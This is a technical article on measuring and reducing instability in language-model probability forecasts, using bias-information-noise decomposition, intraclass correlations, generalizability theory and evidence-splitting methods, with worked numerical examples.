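Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Satopää and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to separate the reasons, the bias-information-noise (BIN) model. It assumes that each event has a hidden score and happens if the score is above zero. The forecaster sees an imperfect signal of that score and turns it into a probability. Three quantities describe the signal:

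- bias, how far the signal is too high or too low on average
- information, how closely the signal follows the hidden score
- noise, the variation in the signal that has nothing to do with the hidden score

A forecaster who adds ten points to every forecast is biased. One who adds or subtracts ten points depending on a coin toss is noisy, and one who never reads the news lacks information. A statistician estimates bias, noise and information from a set of forecasts and outcomes, then estimates how much each contributes to the difference in Brier score between two forecasters.

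*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used BIN to compare five versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. Each was trained on about 7,000 questions drawn from news events, and the only planned difference was the scoring rule used to reward forecasts. All five rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The log rule punishes confident mistakes most severely. The Beta(2,8) rule puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

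The researchers then took five forecasts from each version on 965 new questions. The table shows each version's estimated improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's Brier score. A negative number means the version got worse in that respect.

| Training rule | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
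| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Most of the gain came from removing bias. The log and Brier versions improved by almost the same amount, but part of the log version's gain came from becoming less noisy, and part of the Brier version's came from using more information. Turtel and colleagues trained each of these two versions three more times and found the same difference, but the ranking by average score was not consistent. They trained the other three versions only once, so small differences among those could be chance. The results also come from a single base model.

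The log rule's harsh penalty may discourage stray extreme forecasts, which would explain why its forecasts were less noisy, but the experiment didn't test that. Averaging several runs can reduce noise but can't supply missing information, so it can improve the Brier version's forecasts more.

Noise in the BIN sense includes more than random variation between runs. By the BIN estimate, the Beta(8,8) version was noisier than the untrained model, so if the extra noise came from variation between runs, combining several runs should have helped it more. But taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Beta(8,8) version's Brier score by only 0.003, compared with 0.007 for the untrained model. Much of its noise was probably the same in every run. A model might, for example, overreact to an irrelevant phrase in one question and a different phrase in the next, and do so identically each time. That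 model would look perfectly stable when given the same prompt again, and the error would show up only if the wording or the order of the evidence changed.

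## Measuring the reliability of a probability forecaster

Psychologists have long had methods for separating what a test score shows about a person from the effects of the day, the examiner and the choice of questions. These methods apply to a model's forecasts with few changes. Researchers can use them to compare run-to-run noise, wording sensitivity and evidence-order effects, and to predict which of these is worth averaging over. But the resulting reliability coefficients are easy to misread because they depend on the questions as well as the forecaster.

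### True scores and errors

Classical test theory, the oldest of these methods, treats each observed score as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get over a very large number of equivalent measurements. For a model forecasting an event, it is the average probability the model would give across all the wordings, evidence orders and runs that its user considers equivalent. Despite its name, the true score can be far from the real probability of the event.

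Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences between true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Nobody can observe a true score, so psychologists estimate reliability by measuring the same people more than once. They repeat the same test to estimate test-retest reliability, or give a different version meant to measure the same thing to estimate parallel-forms reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) matches reruns of a prompt to test-retest reliability and rewordings to parallel forms. A prompt with the same evidence in a new order is also a parallel form, but order and wording are worth measuring separately because their effects can differ in size.

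A person may remember the first test or be more tired during the second. A model starts fresh each time, but the workflow paper warns about caching, where the provider's software stores an answer and returns it when the same request arrives again. The answers would then match perfectly, however noisy the model is.

The time between tests can matter too. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes replaying 100 byte-identical ranking requests at least a day later, of which only 78 produced the same ranking. In comparisons of many sets of runs, the median agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% across days, so almost all the disagreement was ordinary run-to-run noise. A next-day retest alone could not have distinguished that noise from a change in the model.

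A perfect retest result can also be very weak evidence of reliability. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, tested how well the confidence of eight models matched their correctness. Some of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 3 27B, gave byte-identical outputs across 40 repeats, for a test-retest correlation of 1.00. The models whose outputs varied had a correlation of 0.929 over 120 repeats. Oliveira calls this "code-stability" and distinguishes it from reliability across alternate forms, because every repeat used the same prompt.

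### Why a correlation can miss a shift

The simplest retest statistic is the correlation between two sets of answers. Suppose a model gives three events probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, then 30%, 60% and 90% after the prompt is reworded. The correlation is 1, even though every forecast rose by ten percentage points.

Evidence order can easily have this effect. If the recency effect in the criminal cases had been the same size for every defendant, the ratings in the two orders would have correlated perfectly.

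The intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement counts such a shift as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each measurement as the overall mean, plus the difference between this item and the mean, plus a shift that affects every item in this condition, plus noise. For forecasts, the items are questions and the conditions could be two wordings. The coefficient is then:

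ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance of shifts + variance of noise)

To estimate it from n questions and k conditions, a researcher calculates:

ICC = (B − E) / [B + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(C − E)]

B is k times the variance of the question averages, C is n times the variance of the condition averages, and E is the variance that remains after removing both. In the example, the question averages are 25, 55 and 85, so B = 2 × 900 = 1,800. The condition averages are 50 and 60, so C = 3 × 50 = 150. No variance remains, so E = 0, and the ICC is 1,800 / (1,800 + 100) = 0.95.

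The ICC falls only slightly when every forecast moves by ten points, because the original forecasts are so far apart. If they had been 45%, 50% and 55%, the same shift would have given an ICC of 0.33.

Another version, the consistency ICC, leaves out the shift term and equals 1 in both examples. Unlike a correlation, it penalises a change of scale. If forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% become 30%, 50% and 70%, the correlation is 1 but the consistency ICC is 0.80. A consistency ICC well above the absolute ICC is a sign of a systematic shift, and Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when there is one.

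Whether to measure consistency or absolute agreement depends on the use. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking the highest-rated items, but a fixed cutoff requires absolute agreement. An investor choosing the ten most promising drug trials can ignore a uniform shift in the forecasts, but a trader who buys whenever the forecast is above 60% can't. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses both to compare model judges with human ones, since a model might rank responses as people do but score all of them too generously.

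An ICC can describe either one answer or an average of several, and it can be calculated with different formulas, so "ICC = 0.9" is ambiguous on its own. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) reports values above 0.999 for averages of four runs, while the single-run values for one group of measures averaged 0.67. It advises interpreting the two separately. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on which formula to use for retests, even in medicine, where the ICC is routine.

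### Splitting the error into facets

The ICC treats all unwanted variation as coming from one kind of repetition, whereas generalizability theory splits it into separate sources, called facets. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models, starts with the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart. For a forecaster, that is the forecasting question. The researcher then chooses the facets, such as evidence order, wording and run, and decides which conditions of each count as equivalent, excluding, for example, rewordings that add information.

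A generalizability study (G-study) estimates how much variance comes from each source. If a researcher sends each prompt twice, half the average squared difference between the two answers estimates the run variance. If the wording also changes between the two answers, the same calculation estimates the run variance plus the wording variance, so subtracting the run variance leaves the wording variance. The variance from evidence order can be estimated the same way, which is another reason why a shuffling experiment needs reruns of the original order. Researchers usually estimate all the components at once with a mixed-effects model, a type of regression with several sources of random variation.

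A decision study (D-study) then predicts the reliability of untried designs. Averaging over several conditions of a facet divides that facet's variance by the number of conditions.

Kishore illustrates this with simulated data in which three models rate 120 emails from English learners asking a professor for more time. Each model rates each email five times under each of four wordings of the instructions. Unlike the "ranking" coefficient, the "level" coefficient includes uniform shifts.

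| Wordings × models × runs | Answers per email | Ranking | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Reliability estimated from reruns of a single prompt and model would have been about 0.93. It falls to 0.74 once wordings and models count as sources of error. If a model consistently overrates one email under one wording, all five reruns contain the same error, and a rerun check can't distinguish it from a real difference between emails. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so the table illustrates the method and is not evidence about real models.

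The simulation also includes a deliberate bias in which the simulated models score longer emails higher than human raters do, by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length. None of the reliability coefficients reveals this bias, because all the models share it. The bias raises the coefficients, because it increases the differences between the emails' scores. A forecaster that overestimates the probability of dramatic events under every wording and order would also get higher reliability coefficients.

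Whether a facet counts as error depends on what the user wants to claim. If the same three models will always do the rating, Kishore treats them as fixed, and the ranking coefficient for the 4 × 3 × 1 design rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure applies only to that panel. Similarly, someone who always lists news articles by date could treat evidence order as fixed. The coefficient would rise, but any order effect would still affect the forecasts.

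In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied the theory to real data by having three models judge whether 141 responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and wordings that shifted one judge more than another added 12.4%. Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%.

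Wording may still matter for a single forecast despite that last figure, because Messing's percentages describe uncertainty in an average over all 141 responses, where errors specific to one response mostly cancel. Run-to-run noise was large for individual responses but also contributed less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models' average Brier scores than for deciding how far to rely on one forecast.

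Messing also shows how many measurements a D-study can save. Using three wordings and three judges, with no reruns, reduced the standard error by 49% and required nine times as many measurements as the basic design. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs reduced it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many measurements as the basic design.

Models can also disagree widely in other tasks. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several qualities, and on average only 34.4% of the variance came from differences between the texts. For a quality with this average share, averaging the scores of all seven models would raise the level coefficient from 0.34 to 0.79.

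*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands models recommend, switches from a single intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to generalizability theory because an ICC doesn't show whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both. However, the variances it reports come from a simpler analysis that treats each model-prompt pair as one unit and so can't separate the effects of models from those of prompts.

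### Repeated runs of simulated traders

In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) used a version with one facet to decide how many runs to average. Collodel gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences. For each conference, the model generated 30 traders with different biases and attitudes to risk, and forecast interest rates for each trader. Collodel measured the traders' disagreement by the standard deviation of their forecasts. The object of measurement is the conference, and the only facet is the run.

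Collodel repeated the simulation ten times per conference and calculated the reliability of an average over R runs:

G(R) = variance between conferences / (variance between conferences + variance within conferences / R)

A single run had a reliability between 0.1 and 0.5, and the average of ten runs had a reliability of about 0.75. These figures are probably too high, because Collodel estimates the variance between conferences from ten-run averages, and the variance of those averages includes a tenth of the variance between runs. Subtracting that tenth would lower a ten-run figure of 0.75 to 0.67. The correction is much larger when most of the variance is between runs. A single-run figure of 0.1 implies 0.53 for ten runs by Collodel's calculation, but only 0.1 after the correction.

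*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) solves the same formula for the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability. For a target of 0.8, that number is 4(1 − r)/r, where r is the reliability of one run, so it takes 4 runs if r is 0.5 and 36 if r is 0.1.

Collodel's ten runs used the same prompt, so G(R) measures reliability only across reruns of that prompt. It also measures how reliable the level of disagreement is, and the model's interest rate forecast could be more or less stable.

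### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a G-study of a forecaster finds the following variances, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between questions | 0.040 | 20 points |
| Evidence order | 0.001 | 3.2 points |
| Wording | 0.002 | 4.5 points |
| Runs | 0.0016 | 4.0 points |

The order, wording and run errors are specific to each question. A wording that raises one forecast may lower another, so there is no uniform shift and the ranking and level coefficients are equal. For a single answer, the coefficient is:

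0.040 / (0.040 + 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.0016) = 0.90

Averaging five answers to a question divides the run, wording and order variances by five if each answer comes from a prompt with a new wording and a new order. Sending the same prompt five times reduces only the run variance.

| Design | Error variance | Typical error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.0046 | 6.8 points | 0.90 |
| Five reruns of one prompt | 0.0033 | 5.8 points | 0.92 |
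| Five answers, each with a fresh wording and order | 0.0009 | 3.0 points | 0.98 |

Both five-answer designs take about the same amount of compute. Even unlimited reruns could only raise the coefficient to 0.040 / 0.043 = 0.93. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates this kind of ceiling for models' scores on a coding benchmark. A rerun check would still overstate the forecaster's reliability, at 0.96, because it counts the order and wording errors as real differences between questions.

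Suppose the user gives the forecaster a set of late-stage drug trials that all look fairly likely to finish. The variance between questions drops to 0.005, a standard deviation of seven points. The coefficient for a single answer becomes 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0046) = 0.52, although the forecaster is unchanged and its typical error is still 6.8 points. The coefficient would rise again if the user added some trials with obvious outcomes.

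A coefficient of 0.52 means that almost half of the variation in the forecasts is error. That is useful to know for ranking these particular trials, but the coefficient is misleading as a description of the forecaster.

### Three coefficients that don't isolate the judge

The same confusion can arise when researchers use language models to judge written answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines three statistics that are appealing because researchers can compute them from one round of judging, without correct labels. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, and chose which of the claims each answer contained, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was present, and Zhu analysed the 180 answers with readable verdicts. The model was wrong on 4.7% of the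 claims, nearly always because it accepted one that was absent.

The Kuder-Richardson coefficient (KR-20) measures whether answers that contain one claim on the checklist also tend to contain the others:

KR-20 = [K / (K − 1)] × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²]

In the KR-20 formula, K is the number of claims, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with claim j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Since a perfect judge would get almost the same value as Claude, 0.52 does not measure Claude's reliability as a judge.

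As in the worked example, KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. When Zhu simulated judges with the same 4.7% error rate and changed only the spread in answer quality, the average KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. A simulated judge with a 20% error rate got 0.457, slightly more than the 0.451 that a judge with a 10% error rate got on a less varied set of answers. Errors can also raise the coefficient when they cluster. KR-20 would have been about 0.47 if Claude's errors had been independent, but they clustered within answers and questions, which brought it back up to 0.52.

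For decisions with a pass mark λ, the dependability index Φ(λ) is the average squared distance of the true scores from the pass mark, divided by the same quantity for the observed scores. It lies between 0 and 1 but is not the probability of a correct decision. With a pass mark of five claims, Claude's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers, but the index was only 0.60. For the correct verdicts it was 0.54, although those decisions are right every time. For a trader with a 60% cutoff, the index would likewise not be the share of correct trades, and it would rise if more forecasts were far from 60%.

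Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool and estimates the probability that a pass or fail on them matches the result over the whole pool. An examiner might use it to check whether a student passed because of lucky questions, but someone checking Claude wants to know whether it judged these ten claims correctly. At the same pass mark, Livingston-Lewis accuracy is 0.81 for Claude and 0.78 for the correct verdicts, because it counts luck in the choice of claims as error.

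The common cause is that all the verdicts came from one judge using one prompt. Because neither varied, no calculation on the verdicts can separate the judge's errors from the properties of the answers and the checklist. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge requires either correct labels or a study that varies the wording of the judge's instructions.

Rerunning the judge with the same wording would not be enough to measure its reliability. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores in two runs, which yields a reliability coefficient of 1.000 however bad the judge is. Zhu proposes testing three wordings on the same answers and simulated this design for a judge whose scores never vary under a fixed wording. The coefficient averaged 0.865, so the design did detect the wording errors, but the middle 90% of simulated coefficients ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Three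 wordings are too few for a precise estimate, and Kishore suggests six to ten.

Even with varied wordings, the coefficient depends on the samples being graded. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges with prompts that contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to be a judge. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the samples differ in quality. This is a good reason not to apply the 0.7 cutoff across datasets. Comparing several judges on the same samples is safer, though clustered errors could still make a worse judge look more reliable.

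### Reading published coefficients

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models score pairs of responses to 29 tasks on a scale of 1 to 10, scoring each response 50 times. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single run was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which Yagubyan describes as poor to moderate reliability.

The responses were deliberately similar in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so the judges had little real variation to detect. Across both judges, repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, compared with about 0.7 between responses. If the spread between responses had been 2 points, the same noise would have given an ICC of 0.92. GPT-4.1-mini's higher ICC could reflect less noise or a wider spread of scores, and the combined figures don't show which.

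Newer models often get higher coefficients. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ICCs over ten runs in which models answered two survey questions on behalf of 340 people. The ICCs were 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini got 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. Like the figures from Graham and colleagues, these come from reruns, so they don't measure how answers would change if the prompt were reworded.

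Repeated scores can match exactly most of the time and still have a low ICC, so exact agreement can't replace the ICC. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a model scored 57 pieces of medical advice twice. Its risk scores matched 88% of the time but had an ICC of 0.16, probably because nearly all the advice got the same risk score and the few mismatches made up most of the variance. Its scores for agreement with policy matched 84% of the time but had an ICC of 0.83.

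In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), the most stable model had an intraclass correlation of 0.87 over five runs but repeated its marks exactly on only 49.8% of the grading criteria. The most useful number for a student is the typical variation between runs, about a quarter of a mark.

Stated probabilities often cluster together, which makes reliability coefficients especially unstable. On 12 factual questions in Oliveira's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a confidence of 100% eleven times and 95% once, a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 15.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If rerunning either model added noise with a standard deviation of one point, the ICC would be about 0.66 for Gemini and above 0.99 for Claude.

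### What to report

The most useful statistic is the size of the error from each facet, in percentage points or log-odds. In the worked example, the report could look like this, with the deciban figures showing what the same error means at two points on the scale:

| Facet | Error in points | In decibans at 50% | In decibans at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence order | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wording | 4.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
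| Runs | 4.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| All three | 6.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

Researchers should report any reliability coefficient with these errors and the standard deviation between questions. They should also state whether the coefficient measures consistency or absolute agreement, whether it describes one answer or an average, and which facets varied. Readers can then use the errors and the standard deviation to estimate the coefficient for a different set of questions. In the example, this calculation converts the coefficient of 0.90 for varied questions to 0.52 for similar ones.

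The errors can also depend on which questions are asked, because the amount of noise varies along the probability scale. A researcher with enough questions should therefore report errors separately for the middle and the ends of the scale. Anyone reporting log-odds errors should also state the limits used to clip answers of 0% and 100%.

A standard deviation has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a facet pushes forecasts in a consistent direction. If supporting evidence raises the forecast more when it comes last, the report should include the average shift. It should also include the share of questions with very large changes, since an average can hide jumps like DeepSeek's on the cancer trials.

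## Ways to reduce the instability

The best remedy depends on which source of error is largest. System prompts are the easiest remedy to try, but none of those tested on the criminal cases removed the order effect. The remedies below instead change how many answers the forecaster collects, what each answer contains, or the model itself.

### Averaging several runs

Suppose a model's forecast for a question would be m if it were averaged over every equivalent order and wording. The order and wording in one particular prompt shift it by d, and each run adds its own noise e. The average of n runs of that prompt is:

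m + d + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

If the runs are independent and the noise has variance v, the last term has variance v/n. The shift d is the same in every run, so averaging does not change it, and the expected squared distance from m is d² + v/n. The table uses a shift of 3 percentage points and noise with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Runs | Noise left | Shift left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
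| 1 | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The first three extra runs reduce the error by 1.4 points, and the next 96 reduce it by only 0.6. Using a different order and wording for each run would also reduce the shift.

Averaging a few runs usually improves accuracy only slightly. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a single answer from GPT-5.4-mini with the average of two, using the same fixed set of evidence. The second run lowered the Brier score from 0.2510 to 0.2497 and nearly doubled the number of tokens. Averaging out ordinary noise would produce about the same improvement. Noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points adds 0.0025 to the score, and averaging two runs removes half of that.

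The way the runs are combined can matter more than their number. Suppose five runs give 70%, 72%, 75%, 78% and 99%:

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 75% |
| Mean | 79% |
| Mean of the log-odds, converted back | 85% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the 99% answer is, so it is best if that run made a mistake, such as starting from the wrong base rate. Averaging the log-odds gives that run the most influence, which is best if it found a decisive article that the others missed. If the run had answered 100%, the analyst would have to clip the answer before averaging the log-odds, and the result would be 87% with a limit of 99.5% or 90% with a limit of 99.9%.

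The median can itself be unstable when the answers form two clusters. If five runs give 20%, 20%, 80%, 80% and 80%, the median is 80%, but it falls to 20% if one of the higher answers changes to 20%. The mean falls only from 56% to 44%. Someone with enough resolved questions can score all three methods on them and keep the best one.

### Several estimates in one answer

Asking for five estimates in a single answer looks like a cheap substitute for five runs. But the model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in view, so the estimates are not independent. If every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their mean is:

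v × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Averaging five estimates with a pairwise correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to 92% of that of a single estimate, compared with 20% for five independent runs.

In one format, the model gives five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it thinks that estimate is, and software takes the weighted mean. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests this format at length. In one example, GPT-6.1-Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.9%. When asked for a single number, it answered 2%.

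The main study tested five kinds of judgment bias in six model configurations, using 45 statistical tests fixed in advance. Eleven tests found a reliable effect, but at least six of those didn't compare the two formats. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, the five-estimate format moved its answer about 10 points further from 100%.

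The five-estimate format reduced anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, in one model but increased it in another. Jhang showed models a high or a low number from a random-number generator before they estimated a quantity. The anchoring index is 0 if the number had no effect and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the random numbers. The format lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.95 to 0.34 and raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

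A follow-up tested four other configurations on problems with correct answers. Some problems required Bayes' rule. Others stated the same facts once as success rates and once as failure rates, so any gap between the two answers comes from the wording. The table shows average errors and gaps in percentage points.

| Prompt | Error, Bayes problems | Error, framing problems | Gap between framings |
|---|---|---|---|
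| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Short arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for weighted estimates more than halved the gap between framings but doubled the error on the Bayes problems. Even the improvement on the framing problems came mostly from one model, Gemma 4 26B. Without that model, the average error would have risen by 2.8 points. A short calculation did better on every measure, but unlike ordinary forecasting questions, these problems supply all the numbers.

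Asking for weights caused most of the harm, adding between 2 and 4 points to each of the three measures compared with asking for estimates alone. Once the model had written the weights, using or ignoring them in the average changed the results by less than 0.1 points. A forecaster who wants several estimates should therefore probably not ask for weights, and should use separate runs if they want to cancel noise.

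### Rating each piece of evidence separately

The model can also rate each piece of evidence, and the final probability can then be calculated from the ratings by multiplication. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so this step has no order effect. The ratings themselves can still depend on order if the model sees several pieces of evidence at once.

LEAP avoids this by having the model rate each piece of evidence in a separate call. Each call includes only that piece and the question, and the model labels how strongly the evidence supports or opposes each possible answer. A fixed table converts the labels to likelihoods. In one type of question, strong support multiplies an option's odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 (7.5 dB), before adjustments. LEAP can repeat a rating several times and give it less influence if the repeats disagree. Code then combines the ratings with a prior,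 which comes from historical data where possible and otherwise from a call with no evidence.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with prompts that contained all the evidence, using GPT-5.4-mini on 60 tasks:

| Method | Tokens per task | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 5,733 | 0.2689 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.2510 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior and two runs averaged | 11,753 | 0.2497 |
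| LEAP, each piece rated once | 5,869 | 0.2215 |
| LEAP, with repeated ratings | 11,508 | 0.2057 |

For about the same number of tokens, LEAP did much better than averaging two runs. It took a median of 10 seconds per task, compared with 6 for the single prompt. Its advantage was less consistent on the full benchmark of 347 tasks, where its Brier score was better with three of five models and level or slightly worse with the other two. Fewer than half of those tasks were forecasts. The rest were research questions with known answers, rewritten as multiple-choice or numerical problems.

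AuditForecast, the forecasting system that Cao and colleagues built, isolates its judgments from one another less. One agent searches the web, chooses the factors and assigns all the multipliers in a single conversation, so the multiplier for a later factor can depend on the earlier ones.

Cao and colleagues ran the system five times on each of 50 questions from Polymarket. The standard deviation of the final forecast averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below 0.10 for at least 94% of the questions. The wording of a factor, such as the tendency of a share price to stick near 320 on the day its options expire, often varied between runs. Another language model grouped the descriptions of the same factor, and the multipliers had the same direction in 86% of the groups for GPT-5.4 and 88% for GPT-5.4-mini.

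Within a group, GPT-5.4's multipliers had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 dB, partly because the multipliers are close to 1. That is still a large share of what the factors contribute, since on another set of questions all the factors together moved the log-odds by an average of 0.7 dB. Some of the variation in the final forecasts probably also comes from the base probability and the choice of factors. In forecasts for stocks on one date, the agent listed news of an Iran ceasefire as a factor only about half the time, although the news was driving the market and often appeared in the agent's search summary.

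These figures don't show that splitting the judgment makes forecasts more stable. Cao and colleagues did not measure how much the same models vary when they answer directly, and neither they nor Chen and colleagues shuffled the evidence. LEAP's design prevents one piece of evidence from affecting the rating of another, but order could still matter if it determines which of several copied reports the system keeps.

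### What is lost when the evidence overlaps

The drawback of judging each fact in a separate call is that the model cannot account for overlap between facts. It can estimate the weight of a fact on its own, but not how much the fact adds once the others are known.

Rating each fact separately can count the same evidence twice. Suppose good interim results quadruple the odds that a drug trial will finish. The company's share price then rises, which on its own would double the odds, but it rose only because investors had read the results. Starting from 50%, the correct answer is 80%. A system that multiplies the two separate ratings gets odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, and it makes this error in every run and every order. A fact can also be hard to interpret on its own. For example, "Recruitment has restarted" is hard to rate without knowing that the regulator had halted the trial.

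In LEAP, each isolated call also names the source of the evidence, and code keeps only one item from each source. Without this step, the Brier score on the 60 tasks worsened from 0.2057 to 0.2299 and the forecasts became too extreme. Keeping only one item per website also worsened the score, to 0.2144, because it discarded too much evidence. Matching sources would not detect the overlap between the share price and the interim results, which share a cause but come from different sources.

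The agent in AuditForecast has to merge factors that share a cause. On the questions where it merged any, this reduced the average number of factors from 2.6 to 1.1 and the Brier score from 0.104 to 0.088. As judges, GPT-5.6 found double counting in 5.8% of cases with this requirement and 12.7% without it, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 8.7% and 12.7%. But an agent can recognize a shared cause only if it sees the factors together, so their order can influence the ratings.

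A possible compromise is to group related evidence and rate each group in a separate call. Order could still matter within a group, but averaging over a few orders of two or three items takes little compute.

### Training for consistency

Someone who can change the model's parameters can train it to give the same answer when the order changes. Training for accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this, as the order bias of the Ibis0 classifier showed.

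Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small open models on artificial questions such as whether a valve is open. Each prompt gave a prior probability, the past accuracy of several observers, and a list of reports. It made clear which reports were new measurements and which only repeated an earlier one, so the correct probability could be calculated from the prompt using Bayes' rule.

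The training rewarded correct probabilities and added penalties for three kinds of inconsistency:

- changing the answer when a report adds nothing new
- changing the answer by the wrong amount when a report does add something
- giving different answers when two new measurements swap places

The last of these is the order term. If u is the difference between the model's log-odds in the two orders, the penalty is:

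- u²/2 if u is between −0.25 and 0.25
- 0.25 × (|u| − 0.125) otherwise

The penalty grows more slowly beyond 0.25, so a few very inconsistent examples don't dominate the training.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B once with the order term and once without it to isolate its effect. The table gives the results in decibans. Drift is how far the answer moved after eight reports that only repeated existing evidence.

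| Training | Order gap | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for reacting to repeats only | 0.51 dB | 0.43 dB |
| Plus penalty for updates of the wrong size | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Plus order term | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The order term reduced the order gap by 0.03 dB and increased the drift by 0.09 dB. The increase may be chance, since it comes from a single training run, and the drift ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 dB across three runs of the full method on other test questions. Most of the improvement in the order gap came before the order term, when the researchers added examples and penalties that taught the model how far each new measurement should move its answer. This makes sense, because the order cannot matter if every measurement adds the correct weight to the log-odds.

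Qwen3-4B's average drift was 4.4 dB after training on correct probabilities alone and 0.4 dB after training with the full method. The method could help with copied news reports, but the prompts stated which reports were copies, and web search results usually don't. The method reduced the error in Qwen3-4B's updates by only 11% when the priors and the observers' records took values outside the training range.

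Training can also target the influence of a model's own earlier answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its previous answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with a few answers from separate calls reduced the drift, as did training the model with a penalty for drift. Accuracy did not fall.

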